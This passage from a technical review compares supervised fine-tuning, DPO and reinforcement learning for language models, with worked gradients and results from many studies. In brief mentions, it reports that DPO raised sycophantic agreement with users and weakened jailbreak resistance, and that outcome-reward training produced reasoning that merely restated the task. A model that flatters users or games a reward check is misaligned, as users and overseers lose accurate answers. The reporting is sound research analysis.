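The largest gain in the table is hard to reconcile with the claim that SFT is enough when a task's criteria are clear. A program can check every constraint in IFEval, yet Gamayun's score rose from 40.7 after SFT to 56.2 after DPO. A lack of SFT examples doesn't obviously explain this, because Podolskiy and colleagues included 36,200 examples with detailed constraints that they compare to IFEval, though these made up less than 2% of the SFT data.

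*Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) also reports an advantage for DPO, though a smaller one. The original model satisfied all the constraints in 52.7% of IFEval's 541 prompts. SFT left this almost unchanged at 52.3%, while DPO raised it to 54.9%. These are averages over four training runs whose scores varied by less than a point, so the 2.6-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

One reason may be that a rule can be easy to check but hard to follow throughout a long answer. Suppose a prompt forbids commas, and an answer has twenty places where one would be natural. A model that uses a comma 3% of the time at each place produces an answer without commas only 54% of the time. Reducing that rate to 1% raises the share of comma-free answers to 82%. But on an example answer without commas, this improvement lowers the total SFT loss by only about 0.4. If the loss averages 0.5 per token,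 a 200-token answer has a total loss of 100, so SFT can reduce the loss much more by matching the example's wording than by avoiding the last few commas.

The gradients show the same imbalance. Where the comma has a probability of 0.03, SFT on the example pushes the comma's score down by 0.03. If a rejected answer contains the comma there, DPO pushes its score down in proportion to 1 - 0.03, or 0.97, before the factors that scale the whole update. DPO can therefore push strongly against a rare mistake if the rejected answers contain it. The model's own failed answers are a good source of such mistakes. Podolskiy and colleagues took about 5% of their rejected answers from the SFT model, but they don't report how many of these broke a constraint.

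On this explanation, DPO helps when one mistake anywhere can spoil a long answer, even if the rule is explicit. That would also explain why DPO brought no similar benefit in the infection task, where the answer is a single label. Li and colleagues' success with length control is also consistent with it, although their small gain on instruction following suggests the effect is not always large.

The gain from DPO also depends on how often the SFT model already obeys the constraints. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model scored nearly 88 on IFEval before DPO, so it had much less room to improve than Gamayun, and its score hardly changed. But Gamayun's DPO stage also added new prompts and chosen answers, and continued SFT on those answers might have closed part of the 15.5-point gap.

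## Reasoning tasks with checkable answers

A worked solution to a mathematics problem is another long answer that a single mistake can make wrong. An explicit rule decides whether the final answer is right, so the clinical pattern suggests that SFT should be enough, although Savage and colleagues' own exam results cast doubt on this. But the model also has to write the steps, and many sequences of steps lead to the same answer.

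### One right answer, many solutions

In infection diagnosis, the chance of a correct response is the probability of one short output. In a reasoning task it is a sum over every solution that ends in the right answer:

$$P = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} p(y \mid x)$$

SFT on an example solution directly raises one term of this sum and lowers the terms for the other correct solutions, as in the earlier four-answer example. The whole output is therefore not a single label, even when a clear rule determines whether the final answer is correct.

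The rule does make solutions easy to sort. A developer samples several attempts at each problem, uses a program to compare their final answers with the known one, and pairs a right attempt (chosen) with a wrong one (rejected). A problem yields no pair if the attempts are all right or all wrong.

It is less obvious what the wrong attempts add. Suppose the attempts come from the model in training. Let $g_+$ be the average of $\nabla \log p(y \mid x)$ over its right attempts and $g_-$ the average over its wrong ones. The average over all of a model's own samples is zero, so $P g_+ + (1-P) g_- = 0$. SFT on the right attempts moves the model along $g_+$, while DPO starts along $g_+ - g_-$, scaled by $\beta/2$. These directions are

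$$g_+ = \nabla \log P, \qquad g_+ - g_- = \frac{g_+}{1-P} = \nabla \log \frac{P}{1-P}$$

On any one problem, DPO and SFT initially push the model in the same direction. DPO raises the log-odds of a right answer, as it does with two labels. SFT also raises them but scales the update by $1-P$, where $P$ is the model's probability of a right answer, so it concentrates on problems that the model usually fails.

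This result covers only the first step and assumes unlimited attempts. Real training makes many updates on a few attempts per problem, and the wrong attempts can then matter more. Right and wrong solutions often restate the problem and set up an equation in the same way. These shared features largely cancel when the solutions are paired, like the stock phrase in the hospital example.

A right final answer doesn't guarantee sound steps either. In an extreme example from *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), a small model was trained with rewards for final answers, and its reasoning on a number puzzle was a single sentence restating the task. The answer check can also be wrong. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that a standard answer-matching program sometimes rejects correct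 answers, so the researchers added a looser text match and used a model to judge cases where the two checks disagreed.

### Training on right and wrong attempts

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B Chat on such pairs. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they sampled 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 problems and built 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. They added the SFT loss on the chosen solution, divided by its length, to the DPO loss. After each round, the trained model generated the solutions for the next round and served as the reference model for that round.

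The table gives accuracy in per cent. On ARC-Challenge, the model wrote out its reasoning before choosing an option.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on right solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO alone | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with SFT term, first round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO with SFT term, last round | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

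All three tasks have an answer key, but adding plain DPO to SFT changed accuracy by -4.9, +3.7 and -6.3 points. The formatting problem that held back DPO on base models in mathematics does not explain the two losses, because the original model could already write solutions in steps. One round of DPO with the SFT term beat SFT alone on all three tasks, by 7.9, 5.0 and 0.9 points. Starting that round from an SFT model gave the same GSM8K score, 73.1.

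Pang and colleagues tracked the probabilities of right and wrong solutions to GSM8K problems. SFT on the right solutions raised the probability of the wrong ones by nearly as much. This departs from the first-step result above, under which wrong solutions should lose probability on average. One likely reason is that the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which favours tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. Training on such samples reinforces patterns that appear in both right and wrong solutions. Plain DPO widened the margin between the two but lowered the probability of the right solutions (likelihood displacement). The combined loss raised the probability of right solutions and lowered that of wrong ones.

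On GSM8K, accuracy reached 78.0% in the second round, 81.1% in the third and 81.6% in the fourth. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave only 74.8%, so new attempts from an improved model helped more than extra attempts from the old one. Pang and colleagues ran SFT on correct solutions for only one round, so the final model's 16-point lead over SFT reflects the repeated rounds as well as the loss function.

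The SFT term doesn't always help. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), adding it to a version of DPO for agents that solve problems over several turns made performance worse. The paper suggests that the term helps when the SFT model is substantially underfitted, meaning it still has much to learn from imitation. That may describe Llama 2 Chat, which had no special training in mathematics.

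### Comparing single steps

*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) proposed a different remedy. In one of its examples, the model must find the smallest positive number that satisfies a condition on remainders. Its first three steps are right, but in the fourth it adds 2,520 to -2,505 and gets 30. DPO on the whole solution would lower the probability of the three correct steps as well as the wrong one.

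Step-DPO keeps the correct steps in the prompt and compares only the next step. GPT-4 or a person finds the first error. The model then continues several times from the last correct step, and the chosen step comes from a continuation that reaches the right answer. Step-DPO applies the ordinary DPO loss to the chosen step and the incorrect one.

With 5,000 pairs, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 scored 54.8% on MATH after SFT, 55.0% after DPO and 55.8% after Step-DPO. The 72-billion-parameter version scored 61.7%, 62.5% and 64.1%. The chosen steps worked better when the model wrote them itself than when GPT-4 corrected the errors, in which case the smaller model scored 55.1%.

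When DPO compares whole solutions, a single pair can lower the probability of a correct step because it appears in a rejected solution. This matters less across many pairs. If a correct opening step is equally common in right and wrong attempts, DPO raises its probability as often as it lowers it, and the effects roughly cancel. Comparing single steps mainly removes noise, which should help most when there are few pairs and the solutions are long.

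*Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with four SFT models. Step-DPO changed their MATH scores by between -0.8 and +1.2 points. Plain DPO left one model's score unchanged and lowered the others by 3.4, 9.2 and 33.9 points. The largest fall, from 53.9% to 20.0%, came from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on which Lai and colleagues had found a small gain from plain DPO. Beta may partly explain the difference. Lai and colleagues set it to 0.4 in their Step-DPO training for that model, whereas Xu and colleagues used only 0.05 in their preference training. A drop this large suggests that training went wrong, so it is poor evidence about whether contrast between solutions helps.

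Xu and colleagues propose using every step of both solutions and weighting each step by a second model's estimate of whether it is sound. This raised MATH scores by 1.5 to 2.4 points over SFT. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) surveys other variants, which estimate the quality of steps by searching over possible continuations or asking a stronger model.

### Agents that use a logic solver

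*Sequent-Prover* tests SFT followed by DPO on a much wider range of problems. Its models translate each problem into formal constraints and pass them to a logic solver, Z3, which can determine whether the constraints can all hold at once. To prove a conclusion, a model combines the premises with the conclusion's negation. The conclusion follows if the premises are consistent on their own but inconsistent with the negation. The model can correct its program after an error and has up to ten turns to reach an answer.

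The training data came from another model, DeepSeek-v4 Flash, which attempted about 3,000 logic problems and a small set of others, usually three times each. An attempt counted as gold if its answer was right and the solver had returned a verdict on a nontrivial program that reflected the problem's content. This gave 10,785 gold attempts, 464 with a right answer but weak use of the solver, and 2,995 failures. SFT used the gold attempts, and DPO paired them with attempts from the other two groups.

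The evaluation covered 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, with four attempts at each.

| Model | Measure | Original | SFT | SFT then DPO | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Attempts that were right | 85.6% | 96.0% | 97.0% | +1.0 |
| | Problems right on all four attempts | 64.1% | 89.2% | 91.7% | +2.5 |
| 9B | Attempts that were right | 94.8% | 97.2% | 97.7% | +0.5 |
| | Problems right on all four attempts | 85.8% | 92.3% | 93.4% | +1.1 |
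| 27B | Attempts that were right | 99.1% | 98.9% | 99.5% | +0.6 |
| | Problems right on all four attempts | 97.7% | 97.1% | 98.6% | +1.5 |

For the 4B model, SFT accounts for about nine-tenths of the total improvement in problems solved on all four attempts. When accuracy is near 100%, one extra point of accuracy can raise this measure by up to four points, which makes small differences look larger.

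SFT made the 27B model slightly worse, perhaps because the examples came from DeepSeek, which was less reliable on some tasks. On AR-LSAT, a set of law-school logic problems, DeepSeek was right on all three attempts for 48% of the training problems. The original 27B model was right on all four attempts for 78.5% of the test problems, which rose to 92.0% after SFT and DPO. As with Olmo 3, training on the contrast between better and worse attempts seems to have helped where the model could gain little more from imitation. However, part of DPO's advantage over SFT came from recovering what SFT had lost. On spatial reasoning, the share of problems the 27B model solved on all four attempts fell from 91.2% to 85.8% after SFT, then rose to 92.3% after DPO.

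A second comparison in the paper, averaged over the datasets shared by the SFT and DPO evaluations, shows a 4B gap of only 0.8 points on all four attempts. All but one of the 37 benchmarks contribute the same number of problems, so the method of averaging cannot explain the difference from 2.5. In this comparison, DPO raised the 4B model's accuracy by 0.5 points and the share of attempts that were both right and backed by adequate solver work by 5.0. The second measure is close to what the model was trained on, since the rejected attempts in the preference pairs had weak or missing solver work. The researchers used the same automatic tests of solver work to select the training data and to measure the result.

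### The continued-SFT control

Unlike most studies, *Sequent-Prover* also includes a control with the same training compute as the 4B model's DPO stage. The researchers compared the results on 1,000 hard problems from five benchmarks.

| Training of the 4B model | Attempts that were right | Problems right at least once in four | Problems right on all four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.5% | 71.5% | 40.9% |
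| SFT then DPO | 60.3% | 71.8% | 43.9% |
| Continued SFT | 59.1% | 70.0% | 44.0% |
| SFT on final answers only | 40.7% | 65.4% | 12.6% |

Continued SFT beat DPO by one problem on the paper's main measure of reliability, success on all four attempts, so DPO's 3-point gain on that measure is no evidence that rejected attempts were necessary. DPO did better on the other two measures, with 1.2 points more accuracy and 18 more problems solved at least once. Both methods made the model more consistent, but continued SFT lost 15 problems that the SFT model had solved at least once, a loss DPO avoided. Each row comes from one trained model, so differences this small could be chance.

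The last row supports the distinction between a clear answer and a clear label. SFT on the final answers alone gave the model the right label for each training problem, but the model answered only 12.6% of the test problems correctly on all four attempts. Leaving out the steps also removed all practice with the solver, which may account for much of the drop.

The scores in this table are puzzlingly low. Three of the five benchmarks make up the spatial category of the main evaluation, where the 4B model reached 86.7% accuracy after SFT. If it had done equally well on them here, it would have averaged about 16% on the other two, which is worse than guessing on their multiple-choice questions. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so it is safer to compare the rows with one another than with the main results.

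### Reinforcement learning on checked answers

By 2026, developers commonly trained models for reasoning by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer and assigns a score. The most common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes $N$ attempts at a problem, and each attempt has an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average:

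$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j$$

If two of eight attempts are right and a right answer earns 1, each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of -0.25. GRPO raises or lowers each attempt's probability in proportion to its advantage. (Some versions also divide the advantage by the spread of the rewards.) The model then makes new attempts.

In this version, the average update follows $\nabla P$, which equals the gradient of the log-odds multiplied by $P(1-P)$. GRPO therefore gives the most weight to problems the model solves about half the time. SFT has the same average first step if it trains on every correct attempt, because problems the model solves more often supply more examples.

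GRPO gets no training signal from a problem on which all attempts succeed or all fail, so it also selects its own training data. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to compare GRPO with SFT on correct attempts, because an apparent advantage for reinforcement learning could come from training on problems of suitable difficulty. Its comparison therefore gives both methods the same sets of 100 problems, including one restricted to problems the base model sometimes solves.

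Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared GRPO with DPO and varied how often DPO received new attempts. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on mathematics, where an automatic check verified the answers, and on chat prompts, where a reward model ranked them. The first two columns of scores are for the mathematics models and the last is for the chat models.

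| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 |
| DPO on attempts from the original model | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| DPO, attempts from a model refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 |
| DPO, attempts from the current model | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 |

Refreshing the attempts helped on both kinds of task. In mathematics, it mattered much more than the choice between DPO and GRPO, whose scores were within a point of each other. In chat, DPO with fresh attempts beat GRPO on three of four measures. The study had no SFT group, so it cannot show how well repeated SFT on correct attempts would have worked. But it weakens the claim that the criterion alone determines the method, because the same change in sampling improved results both when answers were checked exactly and when a reward model scored them.

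Developers often use all three methods in sequence. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that both Olmo 3 and the earlier Tülu 3 went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning on checked answers. Ettinger and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, and the version that had been through DPO consistently finished ahead of the one with SFT only. However, the DPO stage also more than doubled the rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with a user's view, and the rate stayed high through reinforcement learning.

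Neither earlier stage is strictly necessary. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes how the Olmo developers also trained a series called RL-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. However, reinforcement learning depends on the model sometimes succeeding. In *DeReason* (2026), it struggled to match SFT on general science questions with a small base model, even with more data. According to the paper, this is because such questions require knowledge that a model can learn more easily from worked solutions than by trial and error.

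For tasks with checkable answers, a developer therefore has to decide who writes the solutions, whether to train on failures, and how often to collect new attempts, as well as whether to use SFT or DPO. If the model almost never solves a problem, its own attempts provide neither chosen answers nor rewards, so it has to learn from solutions from another source, usually through SFT. If it sometimes succeeds, its failures become useful, and DPO is one way to use them. DPO on fixed pairs is simpler to run than reinforcement learning because the developer can generate every attempt in advance, but in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiments it achieved only about half the gain of training on fresh attempts.

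## Learning from comparisons when good examples are hard to write

For some tasks, a program can sort a model's attempts into right and wrong. No program can do this for a summary or a tactful reply, but readers can often pick the better of two such texts even if they could not have written either. Researchers call the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognising one the generation-verification gap. Where this gap is wide, DPO may have an advantage over SFT because good comparisons are easier to obtain than good examples.

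### The argument from easier judging

The argument runs as follows:

1. On some tasks, people or models recognise the better answer more reliably than they can write a good one.
2. SFT cannot take a model much beyond the examples it imitates.
3. A comparison shows which way an answer should change to become better, even if neither answer is good.
4. Training on comparisons can therefore make a model better than any of the answers it learned from.

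A model trained with SFT can do better than the average expert it learned from. If seventy of a hundred experts give answer A and A is right, a model that matches their distribution and then outputs its most probable answer is right every time. This works for labels, where experts who are right give the same answer and the mistakes are spread over different ones. It works less well for summaries, because two good summaries rarely share their wording, so no single text is the majority answer.

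Developers can also use judgements to improve SFT, by sampling many answers from a model and training it to imitate the best ones. But this only makes the model's better answers more frequent. Training on comparisons may also teach the model to improve on those answers, as it seems to have done in Zhou and colleagues' study of how people explain bad events.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) was an early application of the idea, before DPO existed. The researchers used SFT to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. They then collected summaries from several sources, including the SFT model, the model in training and the original reference summaries, and asked people to pick the better summary in each pair. They used these choices for RLHF and could then repeat the process with summaries from the improved model.

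In this procedure, a judge may prefer a model's summary to the reference summary. DPO can train on comparisons of this kind, whereas SFT on the references treats every reference as correct.

### Weak answers that improve a stronger model

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tests a bolder version of the claim. It proposes that a pair of weak answers can improve a stronger model as long as one answer is better than the other; the "delta" is this difference in quality. It also predicts that SFT on the better weak answer will either fail to improve the model or make it worse.

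In their simplest experiment, quality is the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model, averaged 5.9 headings before training.

| Training | Headings in the example or chosen answer | Headings in the rejected answer | Average headings after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
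| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |

SFT on answers with three headings pulled the model down towards three. DPO on the same answers, paired with answers that had two, taught it that more headings are better but not how many are enough, and it went on to turn nearly every word into a heading. The lack of a limit helps while more of a quality is better, but hurts once there can be too much of it, as with a friendly tone. It is also why DPO can do harm when the examples already reach a known optimum, as they can for some code criteria. The criterion here is a simple count, so comparisons can take a model past its examples even when the rule is explicit. SFT can overshoot too, since training on answers with nine headings produced an average of nearly 25.

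To test general quality, Geng and colleagues took a public preference dataset and removed every answer written by a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. SFT on the remaining chosen answers lowered Llama 3.2 3B's average on eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 59.0. For Llama 3.1 8B, SFT lowered the average from 63.9 to 56.1 and DPO raised it to 64.5.

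In another test, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B Llama model, so no chosen answer could be better than what the model already produced. Its average score rose by only 0.4 points, but it fell by 0.7 when they reversed the preference and by 1.2 after SFT on the model's own answers.

The main experiment started from the SFT version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. For about 265,000 prompts, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected one. The researchers assumed the larger model's answer would usually be better, so they didn't use a judge to compare the two. GPT-4o's judgments later matched this ordering 80.5% of the time. The table gives results for six of the eleven benchmarks and the overall average.

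| Benchmark | Qwen 1.5B (rejected) | Qwen 3B (chosen) | Tülu after SFT | Tülu after SFT then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 7.2 | 17.8 | 12.2 | 36.1 |
| IFEval | 44.2 | 64.0 | 71.3 | 78.6 |
| GSM8K | 66.2 | 77.7 | 76.0 | 83.4 |
| MATH | 41.6 | 63.1 | 31.2 | 42.6 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 14.1 | 31.5 | 61.2 | 62.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 83.0 | 90.5 | 86.2 | 84.4 |
| Average of all eleven | 45.8 | 57.5 | 57.2 | 63.4 |

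The official Tülu 3 preference data gave a slightly lower average of 63.0, although it used answers from models with at least 70 billion parameters and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements.

Qwen 3B, which wrote the chosen answers, was weaker than Tülu only on average. It scored twice as high as Tülu on MATH, so Tülu's gain there may be ordinary learning from a better model. IFEval is clearer evidence of learning from a weaker one, because Tülu improved by 7.3 points although Qwen 3B had scored 7.3 points below it. Tülu also finished above both Qwen models on AlpacaEval and GSM8K. IFEval and GSM8K have exact checks, so the effect does not seem to depend on abstract criteria.

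Geng and colleagues also ran SFT on answers from larger Qwen models. SFT helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than Tülu, and even answers from the 72B model gave a smaller gain than DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model. The comparison favours DPO in two ways. Tülu had already had SFT on strong answers, which left less to gain from imitation, as the researchers note. For DPO, they also tried several sources of rejected answers for most of the models that supplied chosen answers and reported the best result, whereas SFT had one dataset for each model.

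Ettinger and colleagues also used this method to build Olmo 3's preference pairs, taking the strong and weak answers from two Qwen 3 models. They chose it partly because few open models show their reasoning, so they could not assemble a varied pool of models to write and rank answers. They filtered only the chosen answers because they thought a faulty rejected answer could make the contrast more useful. For the Instruct model, which answers without long reasoning, they combined these pairs with pairs ranked by a model judge and found that the two kinds complemented each other.

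Olmo 3 supports only the claim that training on the contrast between chosen and rejected answers can still help when imitation has stopped working. It doesn't show that weak answers can improve a stronger model, because the chosen answers came from a model much stronger than the one being trained.

### Why the difference between two weak models can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for a simple yes-or-no classifier. The classifier has a vector of weights $\theta$ and answers "yes" to an input $x$ if $\langle \theta, x \rangle \geq 0$. An ideal classifier $\theta^*$ defines the right answers. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, accuracy depends only on the angle between the two vectors:

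$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos \alpha}{\pi}, \qquad \alpha = \cos(\theta, \theta^*)$$

Suppose a student classifier is right 80% of the time and learns from two teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time. Their cosines are $\alpha_0 = 0.81$, $\alpha_c = 0.59$ and $\alpha_r = 0.31$. Training raises the probability of the better teacher's label and lowers that of the worse teacher's. On average, this moves the student in the direction

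$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}, \qquad \langle v, \theta^* \rangle = \alpha_c - \alpha_r = 0.28$$

(taking $\theta^*$ to have length 1). The second expression is positive, so part of the movement is towards the ideal classifier, even though both teachers are worse than the student. With enough data, SFT on the better teacher's labels would turn the student into a copy of that teacher and reduce its accuracy to 70%.

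The rest of $v$ consists of the teachers' errors. Let $e_0$ and $e_v$ be the parts of the student's weights (scaled to length 1) and of $v$ that are perpendicular to $\theta^*$. The student improves at first if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 \langle e_0, e_v \rangle$$

The right-hand side is large if the teachers' errors reinforce the student's own. Unrelated vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the right-hand side is usually close to zero. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of random teacher pairs with these accuracies would improve the student.

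However, the improvement can be very small. If the errors of all three classifiers are unrelated, the student can reach at most about 80.2% by moving along $v$ before the teachers' errors outweigh the benefit. If the two teachers err in the same direction and the student's errors are unrelated to theirs, most of the teachers' errors cancel in the subtraction, and the student can reach about 87%. A good pair of teachers therefore makes the same kind of mistakes, but one makes fewer of them.

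The theorem is consistent with the earlier result that a rejected label adds no information when there are only two labels. When the teachers agree on an input, their labels cancel and the student learns nothing from it. The weaker teacher therefore only helps select the inputs on which the two disagree, and SFT on the better teacher's labels for those inputs would use the same information. The proof uses a simpler loss than DPO's, with no reference model, so it explains how delta learning could work but doesn't predict how well DPO will do.

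### When the difference points the wrong way

A model trained on preference pairs learns whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones, which may not be what the developer intended. In the Tülu experiment, training on the Qwen pairs reduced average resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) from 90.1 to 74.7. Qwen 3B was easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, with scores of 57.6 and 71.1, so Geng and colleagues suspect that the chosen answers were worse than the rejected ones in this respect. This cannot be the whole cause, because training on the official preference data also reduced resistance, to 79.1.

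DPO can lower a model's score even when the chosen answers come from a much stronger model than the rejected ones. The Qwen models that wrote the chosen and rejected answers for Olmo 3 scored 87.4 and 62.3 on IFEval, but DPO on those answers lowered the Olmo model's score from 79.7 to 75.2. When Geng and colleagues trained Tülu on all 21 pairs of seven Qwen models, results improved as the difference in quality grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairs made Tülu worse. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen answers and another strong model (32B or 14B) wrote the rejected ones. The chosen and rejected answers both became less likely during training, and the researchers suggest that Tülu was unlearning good behaviour.

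The two models can also differ in irrelevant ways. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derive how well a single surface feature, such as the use of headings, predicts which answer is the chosen one. If the feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen model's answers and $p_r$ of the rejected model's, guessing from it alone is right with probability

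$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

For shares of 80% and 30%, this is 75%. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because every batch has the same bias. When many models supply both the chosen and the rejected answers, one model's habit appears sometimes in the chosen answer and sometimes in the rejected one, so it is a weaker predictor of which answer was chosen.

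In one experiment, researchers started with a preference dataset that had answers from many models and rankings from a model judge. They then made versions in which all the answers came from just two models, one larger and one smaller. Training on the original data raised the average score of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model by 4.8 points, while training on the two-model versions lowered it by 0.1 points on average. The models trained on the two-model versions still became much better at telling chosen from rejected answers, which suggests they had learned a shortcut. Length or formatting could have provided one. When the two models were Qwen models, the chosen answer was the longer one about 82% of the time. On school mathematics problems, a classifier that saw only formatting ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and essentially every time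 for another.

When Curci and colleagues used nine models instead of two, still without a judge, three of the four models they trained this way improved. Gemma 2 2B's average gain, for example, rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. This fits their explanation, though they did not remove the stylistic differences directly, and the results remained well below those for the judged data.

These findings conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, whose single pair matched the official preference data for both Tülu and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The two studies used different models and different versions of the DPO loss. Length may also have played a part, since Geng and colleagues' chosen answers were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones, so writing more was not an obvious shortcut. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports another failure. Training Qwen3-8B to prefer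 a 7B model's answers to those of a 3B model from the same family lowered its F1 score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points. The paper suggests that the two models had trained on tasks of different difficulty and had adapted in different ways. The classifier analysis implies that such a pair would have fewer shared errors to cancel.

The quality of the chosen answer may matter more than the delta learning hypothesis implies. Pan and colleagues kept the rejected answers at the lowest quality and found that scores rose steadily as the chosen answers improved. Improving the chosen answers also widened the quality difference within each pair, so this result could support either view. But when they kept the best chosen answers and varied the rejected ones, scores showed no consistent trend. These results could still fit the hypothesis if the differences in the second experiment were already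 so large that widening them further brought little benefit.

Results on reasoning tasks raise a further doubt about what the model learns. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics. SFT on solutions from a weaker 7B model made it worse. DPO improved it when the 7B model's solutions were preferred to a 3B model's. The improvement was about as large as that from DPO on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, where solutions with right answers were preferred to those with wrong ones.

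Lee and colleagues then built pairs from one model's solutions in all four combinations of right and wrong answers. The original model scored about 71.1% on mathematics, and every combination raised this, to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when wrong solutions were preferred to right ones. They infer that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. But wrong solutions probably contain worse reasoning on average, so a gain from preferring them suggests that part of the benefit doesn't depend on which solution is preferred. Choosing the preferred solution in each pair at random would test this. Direction did matter in Geng and colleagues' experiments, where reversing the pairs did harm.

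### Learning a judge before learning to write

Delta learning does not require judging individual answers. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) address the generation-verification gap more directly in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They ask why online preference training, in which a reward model ranks fresh answers from the model being trained, usually beats offline training on a fixed set of pairs. In principle, online training has no extra information, because the reward model learns from the same pairs and sampling more answers adds no new human judgements.

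Their first theorem shows that the two methods can have the same solution. Offline training fits the model directly to the comparisons, using the log-probability of an answer as its reward. Call the best-fitting model $\hat p$. Online training first fits a reward model. If it can represent exactly the same set of reward functions, the best fit is $\hat r = \log \hat p$. The second stage then looks for the model that maximises this reward plus a bonus for varied answers, and the solution is

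$$p(y \mid x) \propto e^{\hat r(x,y)} = \hat p(y \mid x)$$

This result assumes perfect optimisation and no reference model. A second theorem extends it to DPO with a reference model, provided the model can represent the best solutions.

Another theorem, from Swamy and colleagues, concerns SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which treats each SFT example as the chosen answer and the model's own sample as the rejected one. In a linear version, whose loss is minus the margin between the two, the rejected answers again cancel out on average because they are the model's own samples, which leaves exactly the SFT update. Ordinary SPIN uses the logistic loss, which gives pairs different weights, so the match is no longer exact. The theorem shows that contrast alone need not add anything to SFT, because linear SPIN rejects every sample, good or bad, and so its pairs contain no judgement beyond the choice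 of examples.

In practice, online training still did better. Swamy and colleagues compared online and offline DPO on the Reddit summarisation task, starting from the same SFT model and using the same settings. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per post and paired the reward model's highest-ranked summary with its lowest-ranked one. The online model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was about 10 to 12 points higher whether training used all the human comparisons or only a fraction of them.

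A second pass through the offline data did not close the gap, so extra training was not the cause. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely changed its result, which counts against the idea that extra samples make the solution easier to find. The researchers favour the explanation that, on this task, a good judge is a simpler function than a good writer, so a model can learn it from fewer comparisons. Online training learns the judge first and then searches only for models that score highly under it. In support of this explanation, a separate reward model predicted unseen preferences better than the reward implied by a DPO model did. A reward model much smaller than the summariser also picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the summariser.

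If this is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is no simpler than writing. The researchers first tested this with two-word summaries, which are nearly as simple to write as to judge. Online training improved the win rate by only about one percentage point. They then restored the normal length but defined quality by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human reference summary appears in the same order in the model's summary. To judge a summary by this measure, a model would need to know the reference, which it could then copy. Online training brought no improvement, even though the model could still improve, since more offline training raised the score slightly.

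Both results fit the prediction, but they come from variants of one task. The ROUGE-L result also has a simpler explanation: a reward model without access to the references produces poor rankings, which make poor training data.

The study only indirectly supports the claim that DPO beats SFT on abstract criteria, because it compares online with offline preference training, not DPO with SFT. According to the study, ordinary offline DPO trains the model to write directly, much as SFT does, so it misses the benefit of learning a simple judge first. Offline DPO can still benefit when outputs are easy to judge, but only through the people or models that label its pairs.

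### When judging is easier than writing

The generation-verification gap does not follow the line between clear and abstract criteria. The table gives examples of each combination.

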